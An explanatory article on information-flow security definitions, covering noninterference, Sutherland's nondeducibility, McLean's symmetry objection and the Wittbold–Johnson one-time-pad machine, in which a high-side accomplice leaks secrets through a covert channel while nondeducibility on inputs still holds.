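# Nondeducibility and its failure against observers who can act on the system

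## High users, low users and what it means to learn nothing

Nondeducibility is a definition of secrecy for computer systems shared by people with and without clearance for secrets. David Sutherland proposed it in 1986. Under his definition, a system is secure if nothing an uncleared user sees rules out any possible secret. In 1990, Wittbold and Johnson described a system that meets this definition but still leaks secrets in plain text, because a cleared user can choose what to type based on what the system has just shown them. Both are part of the study of information flow, which covers what one user of a system can find out about another.

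The theory considers one system with two users. The *high user* has clearance for secrets, and the *low user* must not learn them. Each has inputs (what they type) and outputs (what appears on their screen), and neither sees the other's. The policy allows information to pass from low to high but never from high to low.

Real installations have many users and several grades of secrecy. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, reduce the users to two by assuming that everyone at the same level shares what they know, which is the worst case for the defender. Ryan, in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, handles many grades by drawing the line between high and low once for each grade and testing the system at every line. He also assumes that the low user fully understands the system's design but may not know what has happened on the high side.

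### Covert channels and Trojan horses

An older way to enforce the policy was to control access to files. The best-known scheme, the Bell-LaPadula model of the 1970s, has two main rules: users may read only files at or below their own level, and may write only to files at or above it. If reading and writing files were the only ways to move information, these rules would keep it from reaching lower levels.

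Young (2020), in *Covert Channels and Non-Interference*, shows that one extra command is enough to get round this. The command creates a file at the user's own level, and does nothing if a file of that name already exists. The low user runs a fixed routine that creates a file called F0, writes the number 37 into it and reads it back. If the high user has done nothing, F0 is a new low file and the low user reads 37. If the high user has already created a high file called F0, the low user's create command has no effect, and the low user reads 0 because an attempt to read a file above one's level returns 0. The low user therefore learns one bit about what the high user did, although neither has broken either rule. Young locates that bit in the file's level rather than its contents.

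A path of this kind is a *covert channel*: a route for information through parts of a system that nobody designed for communication.

Information can leak this way even if the high user is loyal. A *Trojan horse* is a program with hidden instructions that runs with the clearance of whoever started it. Suppose the high user edits a secret document in a word processor that creates F0 when the first bit of the document is 0 and does nothing when it is 1. The low user can then learn that bit by running the usual routine. A disloyal person at the high terminal could do the same by hand. Such a program or person is called an *accomplice* of the low user.

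### Noninterference

Closing such channels one at a time is slow, with no obvious point at which to stop. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed a test that does not depend on the mechanism. The test, called *noninterference*, requires that what high users do has no effect on what low users see. They called high users in such a system "invisible" because low users cannot see their activity, though high users can see that of low users.

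Write $w$ for the full history of inputs to the system, in order, each with the name of the user who typed it. Write $\text{purge}(w)$ for the same history with every high input deleted, and $\text{out}_L(w)$ for what the low user sees after $w$. The system satisfies noninterference if, for every history $w$,

$$\text{out}_L(w) = \text{out}_L(\text{purge}(w)).$$

The equation compares the high user's activity with no activity, but it also implies that, for given low inputs, the low output is the same whatever the high user does. If two histories have the same low inputs but different high inputs, purging turns both into the same list. The low output after each history equals the low output after that list, so the two outputs are equal.

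Two small machines show the test at work. Each has a memory cell $h$ that the high user can set to 0 or 1 and a cell $l$ that the low user can set, and both cells start at 0. They differ only in what the low screen shows:

- Low screen shows $l$. (Passes.)
- Low screen shows $l \oplus h$. (Fails.)

The sign $\oplus$ stands for *exclusive-or*, which gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ, so $1 \oplus 1 = 0$ and $1 \oplus 0 = 1$. Suppose the high user sets $h$ to 1 and the low user sets $l$ to 0. The machine that shows $l$ displays 0 with or without the high input. The machine that shows $l \oplus h$ displays 1, but it displays 0 if the high input is deleted. Applying exclusive-or with $l$ again cancels $l$, giving $(l \oplus h) \oplus l = h$, so anyone who knows $l$ and reads that machine's screen can work out $h$.

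Young's file system fails for the same reason. Deleting the high user's create command from the history changes what the low user reads from 0 to 37. Ryan says that catching covert channels like this one was a large part of the motive for the definition, which is still the standard starting point. Barthe's *Formalization of Security* (2026) treats the rule that secrets must not reach public components as an instance of noninterference. It also lists machine-checked proofs for working systems, including the operating-system kernel seL4, whose proof covers a variant of noninterference that lets information through designated channels.

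No single execution can violate noninterference, and the same is true of the definitions that came after it. A 1 on the low screen is a leak only if a different high input would have produced a 0, so judging what the low user has learned from one execution requires comparing it with other possible executions. Ryan states this as a condition on the whole space of behaviours, under which a system that can do one thing must also be able to do certain others.

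### When the same inputs give different outputs

The symbol $\text{out}_L(w)$ makes sense only if a history of inputs determines what the low user sees. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* lists deterministic programs among the assumptions behind noninterference. But many systems are *nondeterministic*, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different outputs. Some use randomness on purpose, as cryptography does. In others, several programs run at once and take turns in a varying order, or the model leaves out internal details that affect the output.

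Suppose the low screen is changed again to show $h \oplus c$, where $c$ is a fresh toss of a fair coin that neither user sees. Whether $h$ is 0 or 1, the screen now shows 0 on some occasions and 1 on others. $\text{out}_L(w)$ no longer stands for a single value, so the equation has no definite values to compare.

Comparing the screen from one run with the high inputs to the screen from one run without them does not solve the problem. With this machine, the two screens differ half the time, and the check then reports a leak even though the screen gives the low user no information about $h$. The check can also miss a leak. Suppose the screen shows $h$ when the coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails. If $h = 1$ and the coin lands tails, both screens show 0 and the machine seems safe. But as soon as a 1 appears, the low user knows that $h = 1$.

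The coin that hides $h$ is a one-bit encryption key, and Ryan uses encryption to show more generally that a high user can affect what travels over an open line without giving information to anyone on it. Changing the secret text changes the coded message, but if the code is good, nobody on the open line learns anything from the change.

Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, trace the early definitions of security to two intuitions that match this split: that the high user should be unable to interfere with the low user, and that the low user should be unable to deduce anything about the high user. The two intuitions give the same result for the two deterministic machines above, but not for the machine with the hidden coin. If $h$ is flipped while the coin stays as it fell, the low screen flips too, so the high user interferes, yet the low user can deduce nothing.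 Sutherland built on the second intuition. Many others also tried to extend noninterference to nondeterministic systems, and by 2001 Ryan could name eight definitions, including Sutherland's.

### Runs, views and strategies

Defining what the low user can deduce requires a precise account of what might have happened and how much of it the low user saw. *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security* (Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang, 2014) gives a suitable one.

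A *run* is one complete execution of the system, with every action and observation in order. For example, a machine might work for a single round, in which it shows the high user a coin toss, takes one bit from the high user, and then switches on a light on the low user's screen to mark the end. In one run, the coin shows 1, the high user enters 0, and the light comes on. There are four possible runs, since the coin and the high user's bit can each be 0 or 1.

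A *view* is everything one party sees and does in a run. In the run just described, the high view is "saw 1, entered 0" and the low view is "saw the light". The low view is the same in all four runs. In the logic of knowledge that Halpern and O'Neill use, a user knows whatever holds in every run that fits their view. So this low user knows that a round has taken place but knows nothing about either bit.

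Whoever models the system decides what a view includes, and a careless choice can hide a leak. Young points out that if the view leaves out the system clock, a proof of security does not cover timing channels.

A *strategy* is a rule that determines a user's next input from that user's view so far. The high user of the one-round machine sees a coin and then enters a bit, so there are four possible strategies: always enter 0, always enter 1, copy the coin, or enter the opposite of the coin. The first two are *blind strategies* because they follow a fixed list of inputs regardless of what the user sees.

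A run does not record which strategy produced it. If the coin shows 1 and the high user enters 1, the user may be copying the coin or may always enter 1. To tell these strategies apart, we would have to know what the user would have entered if the coin had shown 0.

Strategies matter because most programs interact with their users as they run. O'Neill and colleagues contrast this with the older model of a batch job, which takes all its inputs at the start and delivers its outputs at the end. A login system that sends a challenge and waits for the right response does not fit that model, because the user can't know the response until the challenge arrives. The history $w$ in the definition of noninterference is a finished list of inputs and does not specify how the high user chose them.

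### Who is acting, and on which side

A low user can learn a secret in three different situations, and a definition that works for one may be useless for another.

In the simplest case, the low user only watches. Young describes an operating system, KVM/370, that kept programs on separate virtual machines and gave them turns on a shared processor. Each turn had a fixed maximum length, but a program could give up the rest of its turn early. A low program that checks the clock whenever it wakes can tell whether the high program before it used its full turn. The low user then learns one bit, roughly whether the high user was busy, even though nobody meant to send anything.

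A Trojan horse on the high side of the same machine can act as an accomplice, giving up its turn at once to send a 0 and using all of it to send a 1. The low user still only reads the clock, but the bits can now transmit the contents of any file that the Trojan horse can read. The two sides agreed beforehand what a short turn means, so the low user interprets the clock using knowledge of the accomplice's strategy as well as the system's design. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) presents a formal language for this kind of knowledge, which can express what an agent would know if it were aware of the strategy another agent is using.

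The remaining situation involves a *probing observer*, a low user who chooses inputs in order to learn more, possibly using earlier answers to decide what to try next. In Ryan's example, a low user asks to create a file and is refused because a file of that name already exists. The low user chose the name to test and can go on to try others. The high user has done nothing except keep a file, and may be entirely loyal.

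The last two are easy to mix up, partly because the same flaw can be used in both. An accomplice could also use Ryan's error message, by creating or not creating a file under an agreed name. And in the F0 example the low user does type commands, though always the same three, whatever has happened before. The difference is in who adapts, since an accomplice on the high side chooses inputs according to the secret, while a probing low user chooses them according to what they want to find out.

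In Wittbold and Johnson's 1990 counterexample, the high user is an accomplice who acts cleverly, while the low user only watches the screen. Their machine resembles the one with the hidden coin, except that the high user sees the coin before typing.

That machine also shows why the definition must specify exactly what has to stay unknown to the low user for a secret to be safe. Hiding the coin from the low user protects $h$, the bit that the high user types. But an accomplice wants to pass on the first bit of a document, and as O'Neill and colleagues point out, such a secret need not enter the system as an input. Keeping the low user ignorant of what the high user typed may therefore fail to protect the secret that matters.

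## Sutherland's definition: no observation rules out a secret

Sutherland published his definition in "A Model of Information", in NIST's *Proceedings of the 9th National Computer Security Conference* (1986). The conference's theme was "trusted" computer systems, as Isaac reported in *Computer Security* (1987). However, the core of the definition needs only a set of possible worlds and two functions on that set, with no reference to users, clearances or even computers.

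A *possible world* is one complete way things could have gone. The worlds of a computer system are its runs. Purdue University's *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, lecture notes on Sutherland's paper, describes each world as a starting state followed by a sequence of transitions. An *information function* gives each world a value. Two examples are "the first bit that the high user typed" and "everything on the low user's screen". Someone who knows only an information function's value knows that the actual world is one of those with that value, but not which one.

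McLean notes that Sutherland phrased his definition in terms of model theory, a branch of logic. Halpern and O'Neill restate it more simply. Let $W$ be the set of worlds, let $g$ be the information function for whatever needs protection, and let $h$ be the information function for whatever the observer sees. No information flows from $g$ to $h$ if

$$\text{for all } w, w' \in W \text{ there is some } w'' \in W \text{ with } g(w'') = g(w) \text{ and } h(w'') = h(w').$$

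The secret $g(w)$ and the observation $h(w')$ can each occur. The condition requires that they occur together in some world $w''$, so an observer who sees $h(w')$ cannot rule out $g(w)$. If no world contains both, the observer learns that the secret is not $g(w)$, and information has flowed.

### Filling the rectangle

Two of the machines with a hidden coin show how to apply the condition. Here $x$ is the high user's bit, since $h$ now stands for a function. The protected value $g$ is $x$, and the observed value $h$ is what appears on the low screen. In each grid below, the rows are the possible secrets, the columns are the possible observations, and each cell gives the coin tosses that produce that combination.

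The first machine shows $x \oplus c$, where $c$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails:

| | Screen shows 0 | Screen shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | tails | heads |
| $x = 1$ | heads | tails |

The second machine shows $x$ when the coin lands heads and 0 when it lands tails:

| | Screen shows 0 | Screen shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | heads or tails | never happens |
| $x = 1$ | tails | heads |

The first machine passes because every cell contains at least one world, and the second fails because one cell is empty. On the second machine, a low user often sees 0 and can't exclude either value of $x$. But a low user who sees 1 can exclude $x = 0$, and one such observation is enough for the system to fail.

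Purdue University's notes state the general rule that no information flows if and only if the pair $(g(w), h(w))$ takes every combination of possible values as $w$ ranges over the worlds. If $g$ has $m$ possible values and $h$ has $n$, the system therefore needs at least $mn$ worlds. Without the coin, the machines above would have only two worlds, one for each value of $x$. Two worlds cannot produce four pairs, so such a machine could pass only if its screen showed the same thing in both.

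The condition is about single values of $g$, but it also protects every partial fact about $g$. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 10 and the low user learns that it is even. The low user has then ruled out 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so the system fails the condition. Halpern and O'Neill prove a general version of this in the logic of knowledge. They show that when the protected value is everything the high user has access to, secrecy holds exactly when the low user considers possible every fact about the high user's state that is true somewhere in the system.

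### What counts as the secret

Whether a system passes Sutherland's condition depends on what we choose as the secret, $g$, and as the low user's observation. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* gives a program with two secret whole numbers, $x$ and $y$, that shows the low user their sum. If $g$ is $x$ alone, the program passes, because a sum of 10 is compatible with any value of $x$: $y$ could be $10 - x$. It also passes if $g$ is $y$ alone, for the same reason. But if $g$ is the pair $(x, y)$, the program fails, since a sum of 10 rules out $(1, 1)$ and many other pairs.

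The choice of $h$ matters as much. In another version of the program, the low user also sees the difference, $x - y$. If the sum is 10 and the difference is 4, adding them gives $2x = 14$, so $x$ is 7. The difference alone would reveal no more about $x$ than the sum alone, so an analyst who checked the two outputs separately would pass both and miss the leak.

The same notes include a password check, in which the low user types a guess and learns whether it matches. The check fails the definition when $g$ is the password, because every rejected guess rules out one possible password. No ordinary login screen can satisfy the definition, but few people would reject login screens for that reason, since some systems have to disclose something about their secrets to be useful.

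Elections are another example. A published result has to reveal something about the votes, but it should not connect any vote to a voter. *A Cut Principle for Information Flow* (Guttman and Rowe, 2014) applies Sutherland's idea to networks in which messages pass between locations. To express such limits, it adds a *blur operator*, which specifies sets of behaviours that the observer must be unable to tell apart. If three people vote and the result is two to one, an observer may learn the count but must still consider it possible that any of the three cast the minority vote.

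### Nondeducibility on inputs

For a system with a high user and a low user, $g$ is usually the sequence of high inputs and $h$ is the low view. McLean gives this version as the test for whether a system is secure under nondeducibility. It is now called *nondeducibility on inputs*, to distinguish it from the general scheme.

Cassez and colleagues define nondeducibility formally for machines whose high and low users share a clock. At each step, both users act at the same time, without seeing each other's action. The machine then moves to a new state, and each user makes an observation. The machine can be nondeterministic, so the same pair of actions in the same state may lead to different new states. It accepts every action in every state.

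Let $A_H$ be the set of actions open to the high user, and let $v$ be a low view that contains $|v|$ low actions. Many runs may give the low user this same view. Write $K_L(v)$ for the set of all high action sequences found in those runs. This set represents what the low user knows about the high user's actions after seeing $v$: the true sequence is somewhere in it. The machine satisfies nondeducibility on inputs if, for every low view $v$ that can occur,

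$$K_L(v) = A_H^{|v|},$$

where $A_H^{n}$ is the set of all sequences of $n$ high actions. If the high user can enter 0 or 1 and three steps have passed, then there are eight possible sequences, and all eight must be compatible with whatever the low user has seen.

The lengths have to match because the users share a clock. A low user who has acted three times knows that the high user has also acted three times. If Sutherland's condition applied to sequences of all lengths at once, it would count this knowledge as a flow of information, since a high sequence of five actions never occurs with a low view of three, and every machine with a shared clock would fail. The formula therefore requires a full rectangle for each length separately, which allows the low user to know how many actions the high user has taken but nothing else about them.

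Nondeducibility requires every possible sequence of high inputs to be consistent with every low view, which is stricter than hiding each input separately. Suppose a machine takes two bits from the high user and then turns on a light on the low user's screen if they are equal. A low user who sees the light cannot tell whether either bit was 0 or 1, but knows that the two bits were equal. The machine therefore fails the definition, because $K_L(v)$ contains only 00 and 11 when it should also contain 01 and 10.

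### Where it agrees with noninterference

A deterministic system with one high user and one low user satisfies nondeducibility on inputs exactly when it satisfies noninterference. Purdue University's notes sketch the proof, which depends on the high user having the option of typing nothing.

Suppose first that noninterference fails. Then there is some history $w$ for which $\text{out}_L(w)$ differs from $\text{out}_L(\text{purge}(w))$. The low user types the same things in both histories. Because the system is deterministic, the low user would have seen $\text{out}_L(\text{purge}(w))$ if the high user had typed nothing. So a low user who sees $\text{out}_L(w)$ can rule out that the high user typed nothing, and nondeducibility fails too. In the file system with the file F0, for example, a low user who reads 0 instead of 37 knows that the high user has done something.

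If noninterference holds, the low output is the same whatever the high user does. Replacing the high inputs in any run with any other sequence of high inputs therefore leaves the low view unchanged. So every low view that can occur is compatible with every sequence of high inputs.

The restriction to one high user is easy to overlook. The notes describe a system with two high users, A and B, and one low user. A types a message, B types a random string of bits, and the low user sees the bitwise exclusive-or of the two. This is a *stream cipher* with B's string as the key. The system is deterministic because the two inputs fix the output. It violates noninterference because changing A's message changes what the low user sees, yet the notes classify it as secure under nondeducibility.

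To see why, suppose the message has two bits and the low user sees 11. Each possible message has a key that would have produced this:

| A's message | B's key | Low user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 11 | 11 |
| 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 | 11 |

The low user cannot exclude any of the four messages, so the system satisfies nondeducibility if only A's message needs protection. But the low user can exclude twelve of the sixteen possible pairs of message and key, leaving only the four in the table. If A and B count as a single high user whose inputs all need protection, the system therefore fails nondeducibility on inputs as well as noninterference, as the theorem implies.

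Suppose instead that the system generates the random key itself and that no user sees it, as with the hidden coin. The system now has only one high user and is nondeterministic, so noninterference in its original form does not apply. Sutherland's nondeducibility does apply, and the cipher satisfies it because no output rules out any message, even though the output depends on the message.

The definition doesn't depend on how likely each secret is, so the cipher would still pass if each key bit had a 99 per cent chance of being 0, even though the low user would then usually see the message unaltered.

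### The objection that the relation is symmetric

Sutherland's condition is symmetric between the secret and the observation. If the pairs fill the rectangle, they still fill it when the rows and columns are swapped. So no information flows from $g$ to $h$ exactly when none flows from $h$ to $g$. The policy for high and low users is not symmetric, because it allows information to pass from low users to high users but not the reverse.

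McLean built his 1990 criticism on this point. He wrote the condition in terms of probability, with $H$ for the values on the high side and $L$ for those on the low side:

$$\text{if } p(H) > 0 \text{ and } p(L) > 0, \text{ then } p(H \mid L) > 0.$$

The condition requires that if the high values and the low values can each occur, the high values can still occur given the low ones. Since $p(H \mid L)\,p(L) = p(L \mid H)\,p(H)$, the two conditional probabilities are either both positive or both zero, so the condition holds in one direction exactly when it holds in the other. McLean concluded that Sutherland had produced a theory of information *sharing* rather than information *flow*. He thought it better suited to compartmentalization, where two departments must know nothing about each other, than to a hierarchical policy.

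For auditing, many secure systems keep a high log of everything low users do. If $g$ includes the log's contents, the system fails Sutherland's definition, because a low user who has just typed "print" can rule out every log without a "print" in it. The low user has learned only that the log works. Information has gone from low to high, as the policy allows, but the rectangle has the same empty cells as it would if the information had gone from high to low.

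In McLean's second example, the low user picks an identification number from some set, the system shows it to the high user, and the high user must then enter a different number from the same set. If the set is $\{1, 2, 3\}$, three of the nine possible pairs never occur, so the system fails nondeducibility. The low user knows that the high user's input is not the number the low user picked. But this follows from the low user's own choice and the rules of the system, and McLean regards the system as intuitively secure.

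#### Bringing in time

His alternative was to use the order of events. Let $L_t$ be the low values at time $t$, and $H_{t-1}$ the high values one step earlier. His first version requires that

$$p(L_t \mid H_{t-1} \,\&\, L_{t-1}) = p(L_t \mid L_{t-1}).$$

Knowing the current high values should not help someone who already knows the current low values predict the next low values. This condition restricts only flow from high to low, so it allows a high log that copies each low value one step later.

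McLean found a harmless system that violates even this version. Its designers require each value to be written to the high log before it is written to the low file, so that users can't crash the system before their actions are logged. The high log now predicts the low file, although it has no influence on which value the low user chose to write. McLean then tried replacing the single earlier step with the whole earlier history of high and low values. He thought this might deal with the log, because the low history could already reveal what the log was about to contain, but he did not claim that it would deal with every such case. He argued that a real breach requires the high value to cause the low value as well as correlate with it, and probabilities alone may not be enough to distinguish causation from correlation.

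#### Choosing a narrower $g$

Halpern and O'Neill defend Sutherland's approach by arguing that although the general scheme is symmetric, whoever applies it can choose a $g$ that covers only part of what the high user has access to. They call the result secrecy with respect to that part.

Nondeducibility on inputs already does this, since its $g$ contains what the high user types but not what the high user sees. Swapping $g$ and $h$ then gives the harmless result that someone who knew only the high user's inputs could not exclude any low view. But the high user also has a screen, which can display a complete log of low activity. The audit system can therefore satisfy the definition while information flows freely upward, even though the relation between $g$ and $h$ is symmetric.

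This reply seems to me to answer the objection about logs, but it does not settle the example with identification numbers.

There, $g$ is already the high user's input, and the cells are still empty. The system passes only if the high user can type any number and the system privately rejects repeats. McLean anticipated this workaround and accepted that there might be other reasons to let users type anything at any time, but he thought that a definition of information flow should not force designers to do so.

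A narrow $g$ also leaves more information unprotected. McLean credits Robert Morris with the example of a system that turns a starting number from a low user into a secret encryption key for a high user. Suppose someone adds a screen that shows every key to the low user. The high user types nothing, so the only possible sequence of high inputs is the empty one, and no observation can rule it out. The system therefore satisfies nondeducibility on inputs even though the low user sees every key.

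Letting $g$ be the key catches this leak. But if the starting number alone determines the key, the system then fails even without the extra screen, because a low user who knows the program and has unlimited time could compute the key. For such cases, Halpern and O'Neill suggest replacing knowledge with what an observer can work out using limited resources. McLean instead counted the key-generating program as a high input, so that protecting inputs would protect the program and its output.

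Protecting only inputs also involves an assumption about the high user. Cassez and colleagues consider nondeducibility on inputs appropriate when the high user can be trusted not to send information deliberately and is equally likely to behave in any possible way. In their example of a firewall, which lets some packets of data leave an internal network and blocks others, Guttman and Rowe similarly assume that no program inside the network copies the contents of confidential packets into packets that may leave.

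An accomplice breaks this assumption. The cipher with a hidden key is safe partly because the high user cannot see the key and so cannot adjust the message to it. In Wittbold and Johnson's counterexample, the *one-time-pad machine*, the high user can do both.

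## How the one-time-pad machine leaks

The machine comes from Wittbold and Johnson (1990), in *Information Flow in Nondeterministic Systems*. It repeats four steps for as long as it runs:

1. It draws a random bit $x$.
2. It shows $x$ to the high user.
3. It takes a bit $y$ from the high user.
4. It shows $x \oplus y$ to the low user.

The low user types nothing and sees only the results of step 4. This description follows two later restatements of the machine as a short program, one by O'Neill and colleagues and one in Alvim's *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011). They differ slightly, in that Alvim's program tosses a fair coin for $x$, while O'Neill and colleagues assign no probabilities to the choice.

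A *one-time pad* is a stream cipher that uses each bit of a random key only once. In the machine, $x$ is a bit of the key (the pad), $y$ is a bit of the message, and the low user sees the encrypted result.

### Why it satisfies nondeducibility on inputs

A single round can go in four ways:

| Pad bit $x$ | High input $y$ | Low user sees $x \oplus y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
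| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The low user sees 0 in one row where $y$ is 0 and in one row where $y$ is 1. The same is true of 1. Neither output rules out either input, so one round satisfies the definition.

The argument extends to any number of rounds. Suppose the low user has seen a string of bits $\ell$ and guesses that the high user typed $y$, which can be any string of the same length. The pad $x = \ell \oplus y$, computed bit by bit, would combine with $y$ to give what the low user saw, because $(\ell \oplus y) \oplus y = \ell$. The machine can draw any pad, and the high user can type any bit after seeing any pad bit, so a run with this pad and these inputs exists. After four rounds, the 256 possible runs fill a grid of 16 input sequences by 16 low outputs, with one run in each cell.

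If the coin is fair and the high user chooses $y$ independently of $x$, the low output doesn't even change the probability of any input sequence. This is the usual guarantee of a one-time pad. It requires the message to be independent of the key, and an accomplice who can see the key can break that condition.

### Sending a secret

Suppose an accomplice on the high side wants to pass on a secret bit $z$. The accomplice looks at $x$ and enters $y = x \oplus z$. The low user then sees

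$$x \oplus y = x \oplus (x \oplus z) = z.$$

In Alvim's version of the rule, the accomplice copies the pad bit to send 0 and enters its opposite to send 1. Here is the attack for the secret 1011 when the machine happens to draw the pad 0110:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit $z$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pad bit $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High user enters $y = x \oplus z$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
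| Low user sees $x \oplus y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The low user reads the secret directly from the screen. If the machine had drawn 1100 instead, the accomplice would have entered 0111, and the low screen would still have shown 1011.

Yet the output 1011 rules out no input sequence. The high user might have typed 0000 while the machine drew 1011, or 1111 while it drew 0100, and each of the other fourteen sequences also has a pad that gives 1011. This is true even for a low user who knows exactly what the accomplice is doing and so learns the whole secret. That user knows that $y = x \oplus 1011$, but $x$ could be any of the sixteen pads, so the high user could have typed any of the sixteen sequences.

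The inputs alone would not reveal the secret either. A guard who recorded only the high user's typing would have 1101, and with a fair coin that sequence is equally likely whatever the secret is. The secret appears only when $x$ and $y$ are combined, which the machine does in step 4.

### The secret is in the rule

The secret $z$ is neither a program input nor the initial value of a program variable, so hiding all inputs and initial values does not protect it. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a definition of security should protect the high user's strategy, which is the function the high user follows when choosing inputs.

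They write out such a strategy for a stream of secret bits $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ The high user's view alternates between pad bits and entries: the first pad bit, the first entry, the second pad bit, and so on. When the view contains $2i - 1$ items, the last of them is the $i$-th pad bit. Call that bit $b$. The strategy is then

$$g(\text{view}) = \begin{cases} z_i \oplus b & \text{if the view has } 2i-1 \text{ items and ends with pad bit } b, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

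The second line is there only because a strategy has to specify an input for every view. The machine takes no input at any other moment.

Each secret gives a different function $g$, so a low user who reads 1011 learns which of sixteen functions the accomplice was using. The same thing happens in a single round, where the high user has four strategies. If the high user enters 0 regardless of the coin, or 1 regardless of the coin, either bit can appear on the low screen. Copying the coin always produces a 0 there, and entering its opposite always produces a 1. A low user who sees 1 can therefore rule out copying, even though the high input could still have been 0 or 1. Wittbold and Johnson's repair, nondeducibility on strategies, forbids the low user from ruling out strategies in this way.

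### What the low user has to know

Only someone who knows the rule can read the bits 1011 as a message. If the high user is typing ordinary data, the low screen shows random-looking bits, which will sometimes include 1011.

Huang and van der Meyden make this point precisely with an example loosely based on those in the 1990 paper. A high sender has a secret bit $s$, and an encryption component sends it over an open line that the low user can read. The component sees both $s$ and a key bit $k$, and can put either $s \oplus k$ or $s \oplus \bar{k}$ on the line, where $\bar{k}$ is the opposite of $k$. An honest component always sends $s \oplus k$, so the low user learns nothing about $s$. A corrupt component sends $s \oplus k$ when $k$ is 0 and $s \oplus \bar{k}$ when $k$ is 1. In both cases it combines $s$ with 0, so the line carries $s$ itself.

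Huang and van der Meyden then compare two low users. The first knows only that the component is following some strategy based on what it sees, and can never deduce $s$, because whatever is on the line could have come from honest encryption. The second knows that the component is following the corrupt strategy, and can deduce $s$ as soon as it is sent. They suggest that a low user could know this by having planted a virus in the component.

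Whoever writes the virus chooses the rule, so nothing has to pass from the low user to the high side while the system is running. For the one-time-pad machine, the two sides need to agree only on the rule $y = x \oplus z$ and on which rounds carry the message, and the low user doesn't need to know the pad.

A low user with no such agreement might still guess what was going on if a screen that normally shows noise started to show a page of English, since that would be unlikely to happen by chance. But under nondeducibility, a user deduces something only when an observation rules out a possibility, and this user can't rule out innocent typing because some pad could have turned it into the same page.

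### A leak that does not depend on odds

Once the two sides have agreed on the rule, every bit arrives correctly in every run. The value of $x$ cancels out, so this holds whether the coin is fair or lands heads 99 times in 100.

This distinguishes the attack from a more familiar criticism of nondeducibility. Alvim objects that the definition can accept a system in which every secret is possible but one is far more likely than the rest, such as the cipher whose hidden key bits are nearly always 0. Choosing the key bits with a fair coin would fix that cipher but would not stop the accomplice. Adding probabilities to the definition would therefore not be enough if it still protected only what the high user types, because with a fair coin the probability of each input sequence stays the same throughout the attack.

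### Why not simply tell someone?

A natural objection is that a high user who wants to leak a secret does not need a machine, because they could memorize the secret and tell someone in person. If we have to trust the high user not to do that, we might as well trust them not to misuse the pad.

I think this objection is mostly right for human users, since no property of a computer system can stop people from talking. But O'Neill and colleagues also count programs as users, and a Trojan horse can pass on what it reads only through the system. If the system blocks the ordinary routes to the low side, the program's only remaining route is a covert channel.

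Cassez and colleagues accept nondeducibility on inputs when the high side is trusted, but for this reason they consider it too weak when an attacker may have planted a Trojan horse there.

Alvim describes a covert channel in which a high user sends a bit by either revoking or not revoking a low user's permission to write to a file. A disloyal person who can do this probably has easier ways to leak a secret, but a Trojan horse may not.

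The defender can't always cut the program off. The encryption component in Huang and van der Meyden's example has to read secrets and write to an open line to do its job. Even when corrupt, it uses only the two operations that the system allows. It leaves a trace in this case, because a receiver who decrypts in the usual way, by combining the bit on the line with $k$, gets the wrong bit whenever $k$ is 1.

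The one-time-pad machine doesn't have to leave even that trace, because nobody expects $y$ to have a particular value. A guard who recorded both $x$ and $y$ could combine them to recover the secret document. But if the accomplice first encrypted the document with a key agreed with the low user, the guard would recover only what looks like noise.

### The same leak in a machine with a clock

Cassez and colleagues rebuild the example for their model, in which the users share a clock. Because both users act at the same moment, the high user needs two steps to send a bit. The coin lands in the first step, and the high user responds to it in the second.

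The machine starts in state $s_0$. Whatever the high user does first, the machine moves to either $s_1$ or $s_2$, and neither user controls which. The high user sees 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$, while the low user sees 0 in both. The high user then enters a second bit, and the low user sees the exclusive-or of that bit and the bit the high user has just seen. The low user has only one possible action, so they can only watch.

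Suppose the low user finally sees 0. These are the ways it could have happened:

| State after the first step | High user's second input | Possible sequences of two high inputs |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | 0 | 00, 10 |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 01, 11 |

All four sequences appear, because the first input has no effect. If the low user finally sees 1, the second inputs in the table swap places and all four sequences appear again. The machine therefore satisfies nondeducibility on inputs.

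To send a bit $b$, the high user enters $b$ in state $s_1$ and the opposite of $b$ in state $s_2$. To send a 1, for example, the high user enters 1 in $s_1$ or 0 in $s_2$, and the low user sees 1 either way. (Cassez and colleagues' walk-through gives the low observation here as 0, but this seems to be a misprint, since their exclusive-or rule gives 1.) Repeating the structure lets the high user send a message of any length.

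The high user, acting as the accomplice, can tell $s_1$ from $s_2$, but the low user cannot. The same high input has opposite effects on the low screen in the two states, so the high user must know the current state to choose which bit to enter. *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2021) makes the same point about a version that keeps the random bit in its internal state. The high user can exploit that bit only by observing it, which a private channel makes possible in the 1990 machine.

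### Hiding or delaying the pad bit

If the machine skips step 2, the high user never sees $x$ and the machine no longer leaks. O'Neill and colleagues make this change to their program, using a fair coin, and find that each low output then has the same probability whatever strategy the high user follows. The high user then sees only their own earlier entries, so every strategy amounts to a fixed list of inputs.

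Showing $x$ to the high user after they have entered $y$ is also safe. This matters because hiding $x$ may be impossible in practice. The policy lets information pass upward, so the high user may be able to see $x \oplus y$ on the low screen and use $y$ to work out $x$. By then it is too late to change $y$, and the machine draws a new bit for the next round.

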